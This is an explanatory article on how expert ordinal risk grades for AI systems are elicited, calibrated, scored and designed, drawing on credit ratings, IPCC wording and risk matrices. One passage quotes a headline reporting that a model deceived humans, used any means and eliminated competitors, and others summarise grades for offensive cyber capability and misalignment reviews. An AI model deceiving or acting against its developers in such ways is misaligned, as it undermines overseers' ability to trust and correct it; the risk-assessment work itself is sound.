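# Expert risk grades for AI systems: how they are elicited, combined and kept consistent

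## What is an ordinal risk grade, and who gives them to AI systems?

An ordinal risk grade is one level on an ordered scale of risk, such as "low", "high" or "critical". Engineers, doctors and insurers use such scales for dangers they cannot measure directly, and AI developers, academics and campaigning organisations now apply them to AI systems. The grades rest largely on expert judgement because many of the harms people fear from advanced AI are rare or have never happened, so there are too few past cases to compute a rate. Laboratory tests provide some evidence, but someone still has to interpret the results.

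### Risk, scales and expert judgement

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. An analyst can multiply the two to get the expected harm. A 1% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people and a 10% chance of one that kills 100 both come to ten expected deaths, but a government may still fear the larger accident more. For that reason, many risk scales keep likelihood and severity separate, or hold one fixed and grade the other.

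An ordinal scale gives the order of its levels but not the distances between them. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, each mineral scratches the ones below it, but the step from corundum (9) to diamond (10) is far larger than the step from topaz (8) to corundum. Risk grades numbered from 1 to 5 are also ordinal, so a move from 1 to 2 may not add as much risk as a move from 4 to 5. On a numerical scale such as probability, differences and ratios are meaningful too. A probability of 4% is twice a probability of 2%, and the gap between 2% and 4% equals the gap between 6% and 8%.

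Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for collecting and recording experts' judgements. The organisers choose a panel of experts who all rate the same items, and they decide how to word the question and what evidence the panel sees. They also keep the answers in a form that other people can check, which is the main difference between elicitation and asking a well-informed colleague.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why assessing AI risk relies so heavily on judgement. Probabilistic risk assessment is a method from nuclear power and aerospace in which analysts trace the sequences of events that could end in an accident and estimate the likelihood and severity of each. An engineer can break a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates mathematically. Modern neural networks do not divide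 into parts this way, and fine-tuning or a new release can change how they behave. Where data are this scarce, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that assessors estimate within coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of seeking an exact probability. A band is the range of probability or harm that a grade stands for. If no available evidence could distinguish 3.2% from 2.6%, an expert who answers "between 1% and 5%" is being more honest than one who answers "3.2%".

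### An example with five grades

Suppose a regulator asks a panel how likely a given AI system is to contribute to a defined serious harm within a year, and offers five grades for the answer. The scale is invented for illustration.

| Grade | Band: probability within a year | Expected number of systems that contribute to the harm, out of 1,000 with this grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.1% | fewer than 1 |
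| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 to 10 |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 10 to 50 |
| 4 | 5% to 20% | 50 to 200 |
| 5 | above 20% | more than 200 |

The cut-points are the boundaries between adjacent grades, here 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. Severity does not vary on this scale because the regulator has specified the harm in advance, for instance a cyberattack that leaves 100,000 people without electricity for a day. The grade also depends on the period it covers. A system with a steady 0.8% chance each year of contributing to the harm belongs in grade 2, but its chance of contributing at least once in five years is about 3.9%, which is grade 3. Two experts who agree about the system will therefore give it different grades if one is thinking of one year and the other of five.

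Each grade in the table stands for a range of probabilities, but the grades are still only ordinal because the ranges differ in width. Grade 1 covers a tenth of a percentage point, while grade 5 covers eighty points. Arithmetic on the grades is therefore misleading. For example, if one system has a probability of 0.05% and another has 30%, their grades are 1 and 5, which average to 3, but their probabilities average to about 15%, which is grade 4.

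### Why institutions want grades, and what they give up

An institution can decide in advance what it will do at each grade. A safety manager who is told "3.2%" must still decide whether that is too much, perhaps with a launch date approaching. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks AI capabilities that could cause severe harm and uses levels such as "High" and "Critical" to decide what protection a model needs. In *Path to Astra*, a statement of 1 September 2026, OpenAI gave its model Astra a grade of Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to get that grade. The grade required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI had already delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections, and it said that only a group of testers would at first have access for advanced cybersecurity work.

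Grades are also easy to communicate. Wisakanto and colleagues list a vocabulary shared across organisations among the strengths of probabilistic risk assessment. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Yet the Japanese trade publication ITmedia could report the change in Anthropic's grade in a headline, *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, which ends with "raises its risk assessment of frontier AI by one step". The step was from "very low" to "low" for misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Readers who would never open the report learned that the risk had risen, but not by how much, because an ordinal scale doesn't measure the size of a step.

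Grading loses information about how much risks differ. On the five-grade scale, systems with a 1.1% and a 4.9% chance of causing the harm receive the same grade, though one is more than four times as risky as the other, while systems at 0.9% and 1.1% receive different grades. The most information is lost in the lowest and highest grades. Grade 1 includes both a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing the harm and one with a 0.09% chance, which is 900 times as likely to cause it. If the harm were the death of a million people, the expected number of deaths would be one for the first system and 900 for the second.

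A single grade also doesn't show how unsure the expert is. Suppose two experts both answer "grade 3", and each is then asked for a grade distribution, which is the probability they assign to each grade. The first puts 80% on grade 3 and 10% each on grades 2 and 4. The second puts 40% on grade 3, 30% on grade 2, 20% on grade 4, and 5% each on grades 1 and 5. The second expert therefore sees a 25% chance that the system belongs in grade 4 or 5, while the first sees a 10% chance. A regulator deciding whether to pay for more testing would want to know this.

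How much the lost detail matters depends on the decision. If the only rule is that systems above 5% need a licence, the regulator loses nothing by recording grades, because 5% is a cut-point between grades. But an insurer setting a premium needs to tell 1.1% from 4.9%, and so does a later government that moves the licensing line to 3%. The easy remedy is to publish the grade and keep the probabilities and reasons behind it, since a grade can be worked out from a probability but not the other way round.

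### A kind of harm, a model or a company

The statement "experts rate AI cyber risk as high" could be about a kind of harm, a particular model or a company's safety practices. People often confuse these three types of rating, which differ in who the raters are, what evidence they use and what the scale measures.

Experts can also grade a kind of harm rather than a single AI system. In late 2025, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks, one of which combined cyberattacks with weapons development and mass harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the survey as a research paper. The experts spread probabilities over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, whereas the levels of the invented scale measure the likelihood of one fixed harm. Even assuming pragmatic countermeasures, their mean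 probability of catastrophe from cyberattacks and weapons by 2030 was above 10%. That probability covers everything that all the world's AI systems and their users might do over several years, not the risk from any one product. The findings are the panel's judgement, and the panel was not fully independent. Many of the study's authors served as experts, and Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded the study, reviewed its design, though MIT says the bank did not influence the data or their analysis.

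The company that built a model usually assigns its risk grades. In November 2026, OpenAI graded two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), rates both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, but only Astra High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI grades only certain capabilities. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it tracks a capability when the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

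Even extensive evidence for such a grade can point in more than one direction. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many hardened critical systems and write working attacks on them without human intervention, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when a person supplies only the goal. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes benchmarks, trials under the company's own security experts and tests by an outside firm, Irregular. In the in-house trials, Astra broke through a browser's defences in 29 hours, on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and then adapted the attack to the official release in another 12. In Irregular's tests, it solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully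 hardened target. OpenAI also suspected that a perfect score on one benchmark was inflated, because the model may have seen the old flaws in training. After weighing all this, the company graded the model Critical. Someone who had only Irregular's results might well have hesitated, since both conditions require attacks on hardened systems.

"Critical" in this sense grades capability, which is only one part of risk. OpenAI released Astra despite this grade, the highest for capability, because it judged that safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough. Anthropic's "low" grades the misalignment risk from two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one, partly on the grounds that Anthropic's protections would probably limit the harm from misalignment it knows about. Comparing the two grades therefore doesn't show which company's models are more dangerous, since only Anthropic's grade takes safeguards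 into account.

Both developers grade their own products, and outsiders check the work with varying freedom. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed separate parts of Anthropic's report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger of AI speeding up AI research, Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data and again had a right to redact. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because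 a company sets such a threshold well below the point of serious danger. METR did the assessment itself in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of misalignment risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it still needed those companies to take part.

The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades companies' safety practices rather than rating risk. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F, using public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June. The institute calls the panel independent, which here means independent of the companies. Its members have their own views, and one of them, David Krueger, describes the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans as "scandalous".

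The letters reflect the reviewers' judgment of how well a company manages danger. The reviewers recommend, for example, that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. That power directly affects whether a grade such as "Critical" triggers the decision it should, but the recommendation is not an estimate of how likely any model is to cause harm. Anthropic earned the best overall letter in July, partly for its transparency, and in August it raised its own misalignment grade. Mistral, a French developer, came last, and the reviewers' first recommendation was that it publish a full safety framework. A company could fail such a report card for lack of a safety plan even if its models are weak enough to belong in grade 1 of a risk scale, or have exemplary procedures and still run a system that belongs in grade 4.

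## What does it mean for a grade to be calibrated?

A grade that stands for a band of probabilities is calibrated if the harm occurs at a rate inside that band among all the items that receive the grade. On the invented five-grade scale, grade 3 stands for a probability of 1% to 5% within a year. If a panel gives grade 3 to 200 AI systems, between 2 and 10 of them should contribute to the harm over the next year. If 30 do, the panel has graded these systems too low.

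Calibration is a property of a set of grades, so one case seldom shows whether the grades are calibrated. A system in grade 2 that causes the harm may still have had the right grade, because the band allows for up to 10 in every 1,000 systems to cause it. Small sets are not much more informative. If 20 systems each have a 3% chance of contributing to the harm, there is a 54% chance that none of them will. The observed rate would then be 0%, which is outside the band for grade 3, even though the panel graded all 20 correctly.

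A grade distribution has to meet a stricter test. When a panel spreads its probabilities over levels of severity, the levels it gives 30% should turn out to be the actual level about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. A scale of likelihood is harder to check because people can observe only whether a system contributed to the harm, not which grade it was. An assessor must therefore first turn the distribution into a single probability. The less certain of the two experts compared earlier put 5% on grade 1, 30% on grade 2, 40% on grade 3, 20% on grade 4 and 5% on grade 5. The average of the bands' midpoints, weighted by these percentages, is 6.9%. That probability belongs in grade 4, even though the expert's most likely grade is 3, because even a small chance of a very high risk raises the average a lot.

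### Calibration, discrimination and agreement

A panel can be calibrated without discrimination, which is the ability to give different grades to items with different risks. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (Galdran, 2023) gives a medical example. If 60% of a population has a disease, a computer model that gives every patient a 60% chance of having it is perfectly calibrated but useless for diagnosis.

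A panel can be calibrated without distinguishing safer systems from riskier ones. Suppose half of 1,000 AI systems have a 0.5% chance of contributing to a harm and the other half have a 10% chance. A panel that puts them all in grade 4 (5% to 20%) is calibrated, because the overall rate is 5.25%. Another panel that puts the safer half in grade 1 and the riskier half in grade 3 sorts them perfectly, and could do so every year, but both grades are too low. The second panel is more useful to a regulator choosing which systems to inspect first, but a regulator deciding whether any of them is safe enough to release also needs the grades to match the actual risks.

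Raters can agree without being calibrated, since ten experts who all choose grade 2 may share the same mistaken assumption. But experts who give very different answers to the same question cannot all be accurate. For this reason, *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), a review of expert judgement in safety engineering, calls agreement a prerequisite for accuracy. It also distinguishes accuracy and certainty from calibration, using the example of a jar that holds 250 marbles. A guess of 240 is more accurate than 230. A narrow range, such as "90% sure that it is between 240 and 260", is more certain than a wide one. A guesser is calibrated if their 90% ranges contain the true number 90% of the time.

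### Grades without bands

A scale that offers only words such as "low" and "high" cannot be calibrated, because no rate of harm would contradict the labels. If 8% of the systems labelled "low" cause the harm, a critic may call the label wrong, but the panel can reply that 8% is what it meant by "low". An assessor can still check whether "high" systems cause the harm more often than "low" ones, but this only tests whether the panel ranked the systems correctly.

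People can mean very different probabilities by the same phrase. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, discovered this in 1951, after his office had warned of a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he proposed tying each word to a range. "Probable", for instance, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points.

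The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, adopted a scale of this kind. Budescu and two co-workers first tested how the American public understood sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) extended the work to 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. One sentence described more frequent heat waves and heavy rain as "very likely", which in the IPCC's guidelines means a probability above 90%. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of participants took it to mean around 70%. Printing the numbers next to the words helped, and for the most extreme terms it doubled the share of readings that matched the guidelines.

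Translation adds to the problem. *Lost in translation* compared how members of the public in Britain and China read the IPCC's probability terms, and found that the Chinese readings were further from the IPCC's definitions and more varied. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let its writers give a narrower range wherever the evidence supports one, such as "likely (65%–75%)".

These participants were laypeople, so the studies mainly show how the public interprets a grade after experts publish it. If events that the IPCC calls "very likely" happen 95% of the time, its writers are calibrated, but readers who take the phrase to mean 70% get a forecast that is far too cautious. Rae and Alexander cite research in which individual interpretations of terms like "medium likelihood" vary widely, so two experts who pick the same term probably also have different ranges in mind.

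Numerical anchors don't fully remove the ambiguity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts, defines "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The researchers concede that these may not be equivalent, since authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The thresholds they quote also put "severe" losses between $100 million and $10 billion, so it isn't clear how to grade a $50 billion loss. Anyone checking the forecasts in 2030 will have to settle such cases first.

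### Scoring a forecast over several grades

Once the outcome is known, an assessor needs a number for how far the forecast was from it. The ranked probability score, which Edward Epstein proposed in 1969, has long been popular with weather forecasters. It works with cumulative probabilities, meaning the probability of a given level or anything lower. For K levels the score is

RPS = (F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + … + (F₍K−1₎ − O₍K−1₎)²

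where Fₖ is the forecast probability of level k or lower, and Oₖ is 1 if the outcome was at level k or lower and 0 if it was higher. The top level drops out because both cumulative figures are always 1 there. Zero is a perfect score.

Suppose an expert assigns probabilities of 10%, 50%, 30%, 8% and 2% to severity levels 1 to 5, and the harm turns out to be at level 3.

| Level | Forecast | Cumulative forecast | Cumulative outcome | Squared difference |
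|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.3600 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

The total is 0.3804. Galdran divides this by K − 1, here 4, so that scores run from 0 to 1, which gives 0.0951. Almost all of the penalty comes from the second row, where the expert was 60% sure that the harm would be at level 2 or lower. Someone who knew nothing and put 20% on every level would have had a total of 0.40, so the expert did only slightly better on this occasion.

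The score penalises distant misses more than near ones. If the expert had put 100% on level 2, one cumulative figure would have been wrong, for a score of 1, while 100% on level 1 would have made two wrong, for a score of 2. The more familiar Brier score, which adds up the squared errors at each level without accumulating them, gives 2 in both cases. Distance matters for risk grades because a government that has prepared for a severe harm is better placed when a catastrophe comes than one that prepared for a negligible harm.

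The ranked probability score is also strictly proper, as *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) notes. This means forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

Galdran criticises the score because its penalty grows in proportion to the distance, whereas people who grade medical images usually want it to grow with the square. Galdran also objects that the score favours symmetric forecasts. If the middle of three levels is correct, a forecast of 30%, 40% and 30% scores 0.09 (after division by K − 1), which is better than the 0.1025 for a forecast of 45%, 50% and 5%, even though the second forecast put more on the right level. Galdran's modified version, which squares the sum of the absolute errors, reverses that order, and it was better at picking out poor predictions on two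 sets of medical images. But it isn't proper. A forecaster who believes 30%, 40% and 30% can expect a score of 0.186 for saying so, and a better score of 0.15 for claiming to be certain of the middle level. The modified version is therefore a poor choice for experts who know how they will be scored.

Some forecasters reject distance as a criterion. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against the ranked probability score and contrasts it with the ignorance score, which counts only the probability placed on what happened. Both scores are proper, but they often rank two imperfect forecasts differently, so organisers should choose the rule before the outcomes are known. With any proper score, the average over many forecasts reflects both calibration and discrimination, and a poor average doesn't show which is at fault.

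### What the record of credit ratings shows

Credit ratings are ordinal grades of the risk that a borrower will fail to pay, and their outcomes have been recorded for decades. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) gives the share of rated companies that defaulted in each year from 1981 to 2024.

| Rating | Long-term average | Lowest year | Highest year |
|---|---|---|---|
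| AAA | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.38% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.38% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0.00% | 0.99% |
| BB | 0.56% | 0.00% | 4.24% |
| B | 2.93% | 0.25% | 13.84% |
| CCC/C | 26.12% | 0.00% | 49.46% |

The average default rates rise at every step down the scale, but by very unequal amounts. S&P describes its ratings as a view of the rank order of default risk, so it measures them with a Gini ratio, on which 100% would be a perfect ordering. The ratings average 82.9% over one year and 71.7% over five years. KBRA, a smaller agency, also found that its lower ratings generally had higher default rates from 2011 to 2025.

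Adding bands to the ratings would not guarantee that they were calibrated. The long-term average default rate for B, 2.93%, would fit in a band of 1% to 5%, but the yearly rate was inside that band in only 28 of the 44 years. It was higher in ten, mostly around recessions, and lower in six. One in 400 companies rated B defaulted within the year in 2007, compared with about one in seven in 1991. A bank that must survive the coming year therefore can't use the long-term average, though an investor who holds such bonds for decades can.

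The same letter can also stand for different risks in different markets. S&P Global, the agency's parent company, reports that 0.34% of companies rated AAA defaulted within five years, compared with 3.49% of AAA structured finance (securities built from pools of loans such as mortgages). The structured finance rate is even higher than the five-year rate for companies rated BBB−, the lowest investment grade, which is 2.31% (Sheridan, 2026). The risks behind a "high" for cyberattacks and a "high" for biological weapons could differ as much, but no one has the records to check.

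Default rates also depend on what the agency counts as a default. In 2024, 59.3% of the 145 defaults were distressed exchanges, in which a struggling company gives its creditors materially less than it had promised. If S&P had counted only missed payments and bankruptcies, it would have recorded about 59 defaults. People could similarly dispute what counts as an AI incident, for example whether a model "contributed" to an attack that the attackers could have carried out without it.

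### How much evidence a rare harm requires

For the lowest grades, waiting for outcomes takes a very long time. Suppose that each system has the same yearly probability p of causing a harm, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no harm in n system-years (one system running for one year, or twelve for a month) is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that p is below 1% with 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a rate of 1% would produce an event-free record no more than 5% of the time:

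0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

About 300 system-years without an event are therefore enough to support "below 1%", and about 3,000 are enough for "below 0.1%". If one event occurs during the trial, the 1% claim requires roughly 470 system-years. A regulator who follows 50 AI systems would need six years without an event to support "below 1%" and sixty to support grade 1 on the invented scale.

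These assumptions are also optimistic. Many AI products run on copies of the same few models, so a flaw in one may be in hundreds, and a thousand products aren't a thousand independent trials. Developers also replace their models long before six years are up. Rae and Alexander report a similar problem in ordinary engineering. Safety standards set target failure rates too low for anyone to demonstrate, even for the least critical class of system in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment. They argue that an expert who signs off on such a figure is really endorsing the design and the way it was built.

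Forecasts of higher probabilities may be just as hard to check if the outcomes are linked. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continue, and the other six more than 5%. If those figures are right, we should expect at least two of the 24 to turn catastrophic. If the risks were independent, the chance of no catastrophe would be at most 11%, so reaching 2030 without one would be evidence against the forecasts. But suppose catastrophes happen only in worlds where dangerous AI capabilities, the risk with the highest figure (21.5%), also turn catastrophic. The chance of none is then 78.5%, and reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence against the forecasts. Better safeguards would weaken the test further, since the forecasts assume that nobody introduces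 any. The paper describes the percentages as a summary of belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

### Substitutes for the missing outcomes

Organisers who can't wait for outcomes may test the experts on seed questions, whose answers they already know, and some also use the results to weight the panel. It is unclear whether good calibration on these questions carries over to the real ones. Rae and Alexander describe a dispute about this between Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe and their opponent Roger Cooke, who developed the best-known method. Bolger and Rowe argue that seed questions mostly reward skill at expressing probabilities, so a well-calibrated person who knows little about the subject can outscore an overconfident specialist. Cooke replies that calibration is exactly what he wants to measure, and that he sees no reason to doubt that it transfers. Settling the dispute would require comparing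 seed scores with outcomes on the real questions, and rare harms don't provide those outcomes. A bad result on seed questions is therefore more useful than a good one, since an expert whose 90% ranges miss half the time on known quantities is unlikely to do better on unknown ones.

Questions that resolve within months or a few years are closer to the subject. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that nobody can calibrate forecasters directly on the arrival of human-level AI, and recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. It also says that extending a track record from such questions to distant ones remains an unsolved problem.

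The largest attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which had 169 participants, some of them specialists and others "superforecasters" with proven records. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions now have answers, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. These near-term results can't validate the tournament's estimate of a roughly 3% chance that AI causes human extinction this century, because someone could predict benchmark scores well and still misjudge how a powerful system would behave or how governments would respond to it.

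Calibration can be tested over decades if the forecasts were collected long ago. *Long range subjective probability* examines forecasts about national borders and nuclear powers that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, some of which could not be fully scored until 2022. Borders rarely change, so these forecasts resemble judgements of rare harms more than most tournament questions do. But the forecasters were familiar with the causes of such changes, and a regulator can't wait 25 years to grade a model that its developer will replace within a year.

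The remaining substitute is comparable incidents, such as past cyberattacks, which an expert might adjust for what an AI system adds. But a list of incidents gives only the numerator of a rate. The expert also needs to know how many systems ran without incident, and for how long. The past cases must also resemble the one at hand. Rae and Alexander warn that experts who rely on precedents that don't fit may be misled by their own knowledge.

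### Rae and Alexander on when to trust expert judgement

Rae and Alexander consider the more general question of what might make an expert's risk estimate better than other people's. They assume, for the sake of argument, that risk is real and that estimates of it can be more or less accurate. On that assumption, an expert's estimate deserves extra weight only if something makes it better.

Access to information improves experts' estimates less than one would expect. In one experiment, insurance underwriters regularly saw population death rates at work but estimated them only slightly better than laypeople. Rae and Alexander find that even this advantage disappears when the answer is unknown until after the estimate. Experts then give narrower ranges than laypeople without being more accurate. They can't learn from experience either, because rare accidents provide almost no feedback. Some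 people seem to have a general talent for forecasting, as the superforecasters show, but only a track record can identify them.

The remaining reason to trust expert judgement is knowledge of causes. An engineer who understands how fire spreads or how a loaded beam bends can work out what will happen in a case that has no precedent. Rae and Alexander think such judgement plausibly deserves special standing, but only for well-understood, local mechanisms. For example, climate scientists can predict how a given rate of emissions will affect the temperature, but predicting how governments will respond to climate change is a very different task.

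AI risk grades usually cover both kinds of question. A security specialist is well placed to judge whether a model can break into a particular browser. It is much harder to judge whether a criminal group will obtain the model, choose a power grid as its target and get past the defenders within a year, and a grade for the whole sequence can't be more reliable than the least reliable judgment in it. A capability grade avoids some of this difficulty by leaving out the later steps.

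Rae and Alexander's paper synthesizes research from several fields rather than reporting a new experiment, and the studies behind it are often weak. They cite a review of eight comparisons between experts and laypeople, none of which measured how accurate the risk estimates were. They establish that nobody has shown experts to be accurate about rare accidents, not that experts are inaccurate.

They recommend describing risks more and quantifying them less, while being open about the assumptions and the strength of the evidence. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, similarly argues that such forecasts are highly misleading, because readers trust a number more than a description even when no sound method lies behind it. That danger is real, but dropping the numbers can also hide disagreement. Kent's colleagues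 had agreed on a description, and without numbers they would not have found out that they disagreed about the risk. An institution that publishes numbers can also state whether anyone has tested its experts' calibration, and on what kind of question.

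## How should the grades be defined?

The designers of a risk scale choose the event and period it covers, whether raters judge likelihood and severity separately, how many grades there are, where the cut-points lie, what anchors each grade, and which safeguards raters should assume. Any of these choices can change a grade even if the experts' beliefs about the risk stay the same.

The severity scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT survey of 272 experts, is a useful example because the researchers published both the full scale and their reasons for it. They adapted it from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and from scales by Simon Mylius, one of the study's many authors. It describes five levels in ten areas of harm, including these four:

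| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Below $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None to minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
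| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

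The other six areas are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment and human rights.

### The event and the period

A label such as "cyberattacks" doesn't describe an event specifically enough for experts to grade. In the MIT survey, "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI as a weapon, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm that could result from misuse, misalignment or accident. The researchers acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. Two experts who foresee the same attack may therefore count it under different risks, and anyone who adds the two risks' probabilities may count it twice.

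Raters also need to know what to compare the harm with. One of the MIT experts asked whether "harm" meant the total harm or the difference from a world without AI, and gave the example of the formulas hospitals use to estimate kidney function. Some overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and are more likely to die waiting. Suppose 150 patients die this way, but 120 of them would also have died under the most likely alternative, an expensive blood test that their insurance might not cover. On the MIT scale, the 150 total deaths are "severe", while the 30 extra deaths are only "substantial".

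Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, studied twelve AI companies' safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing catastrophic risks. Several of the companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards weaken across the industry. A relative grade stays the same if every company's models become more dangerous at the same pace.

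The MIT researchers asked about harm over five years, from September 2025 to September 2030. They thought three years would tie experts too closely to current capabilities, and that ten or fifteen would add a lot of uncertainty without making the results more useful. But raters also need to know how to count harm that continues throughout the period. One expert thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the losses from biased AI models below $20 billion a year. Over five years, losses at that rate come to $100 billion, which is the threshold for a catastrophe, but a rater who considers each year separately would count only $20 billion. The instructions should therefore tell raters whether to add up the losses or to grade the worst single event.

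### Likelihood, severity and the risk matrix

Many organisations ask for separate ratings of likelihood and severity and combine them in a risk matrix, a grid in which each cell has a colour or grade. Here is an invented example, with likelihoods for one year:

| Likelihood | Loss below $1 million | $1 million to $100 million | Above $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | Yellow | Red | Red |
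| 1% to 10% | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Below 1% | Green | Green | Yellow |

The colours can rank risks in the wrong order. A system with a 12% chance of causing a $2 million loss is red, and its expected loss is $240,000. A system with a 0.9% chance of causing a $90 million loss is green, though its expected loss is $810,000, more than three times as much. A manager who spent the safety budget on the red system first would be addressing the smaller expected loss.

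Very different risks can also share a cell. A 1.1% chance of losing $1.1 million and a 9.9% chance of losing $99 million are both in the yellow cell at the centre. Their expected losses are $12,100 and about $9.8 million, a ratio of roughly 810. A single scale of likelihood also lumps different risks together, but the problem is worse in a matrix because the widths of the two bands multiply.

Cox (2008) analysed these problems mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and concluded that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains his proof, notes that the chance of a wrong ranking depends on how likelihood and severity are related. If likelier risks tend to be less severe, a matrix can do worse than random guessing.

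For example, a simpler matrix might divide likelihood at 50% and losses at $50 million. It would grade a risk "low" if both figures are below these thresholds, "medium" if one is above and "high" if both are. Suppose that in a set of risks, the percentage and the loss in millions always add up to 80. A 40% chance of losing $40 million is "low", with an expected loss of $16 million. A 70% chance of losing $10 million and a 10% chance of losing $70 million are both "medium", but each has an expected loss of only $7 million. Every "low" risk in this set has a larger expected loss than every "medium" one, so a random ranking would be better. The example is artificial, but larger losses are often less likely in practice, partly because people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents.

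Cox proposed three conditions for a sensible matrix, which Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) summarises:

- Weak consistency: every red risk is larger than every green one.
- Betweenness: a small change in likelihood or severity never turns green into red.
- Consistent colouring: as far as possible, risks of the same size have the same colour.

The three-colour matrix above fails the first condition, as the $240,000 and $810,000 risks show. Changing the green cell in the middle of the bottom row to yellow would fix this, since every green risk would then have an expected loss below $100,000 and every red risk an expected loss above it. But the matrix would still fail the second condition, because a 9.9% chance of losing $990,000 would be green and a 10.1% chance of losing $1.01 million would be red. Changing the other green cell next to the corner to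 yellow would fix that, but would leave one green cell, three red ones and five yellow ones. Yellow would then include expected losses of a few dollars and of $50 million (a 0.5% chance of losing $10 billion), so a manager would learn almost nothing from a yellow grade.

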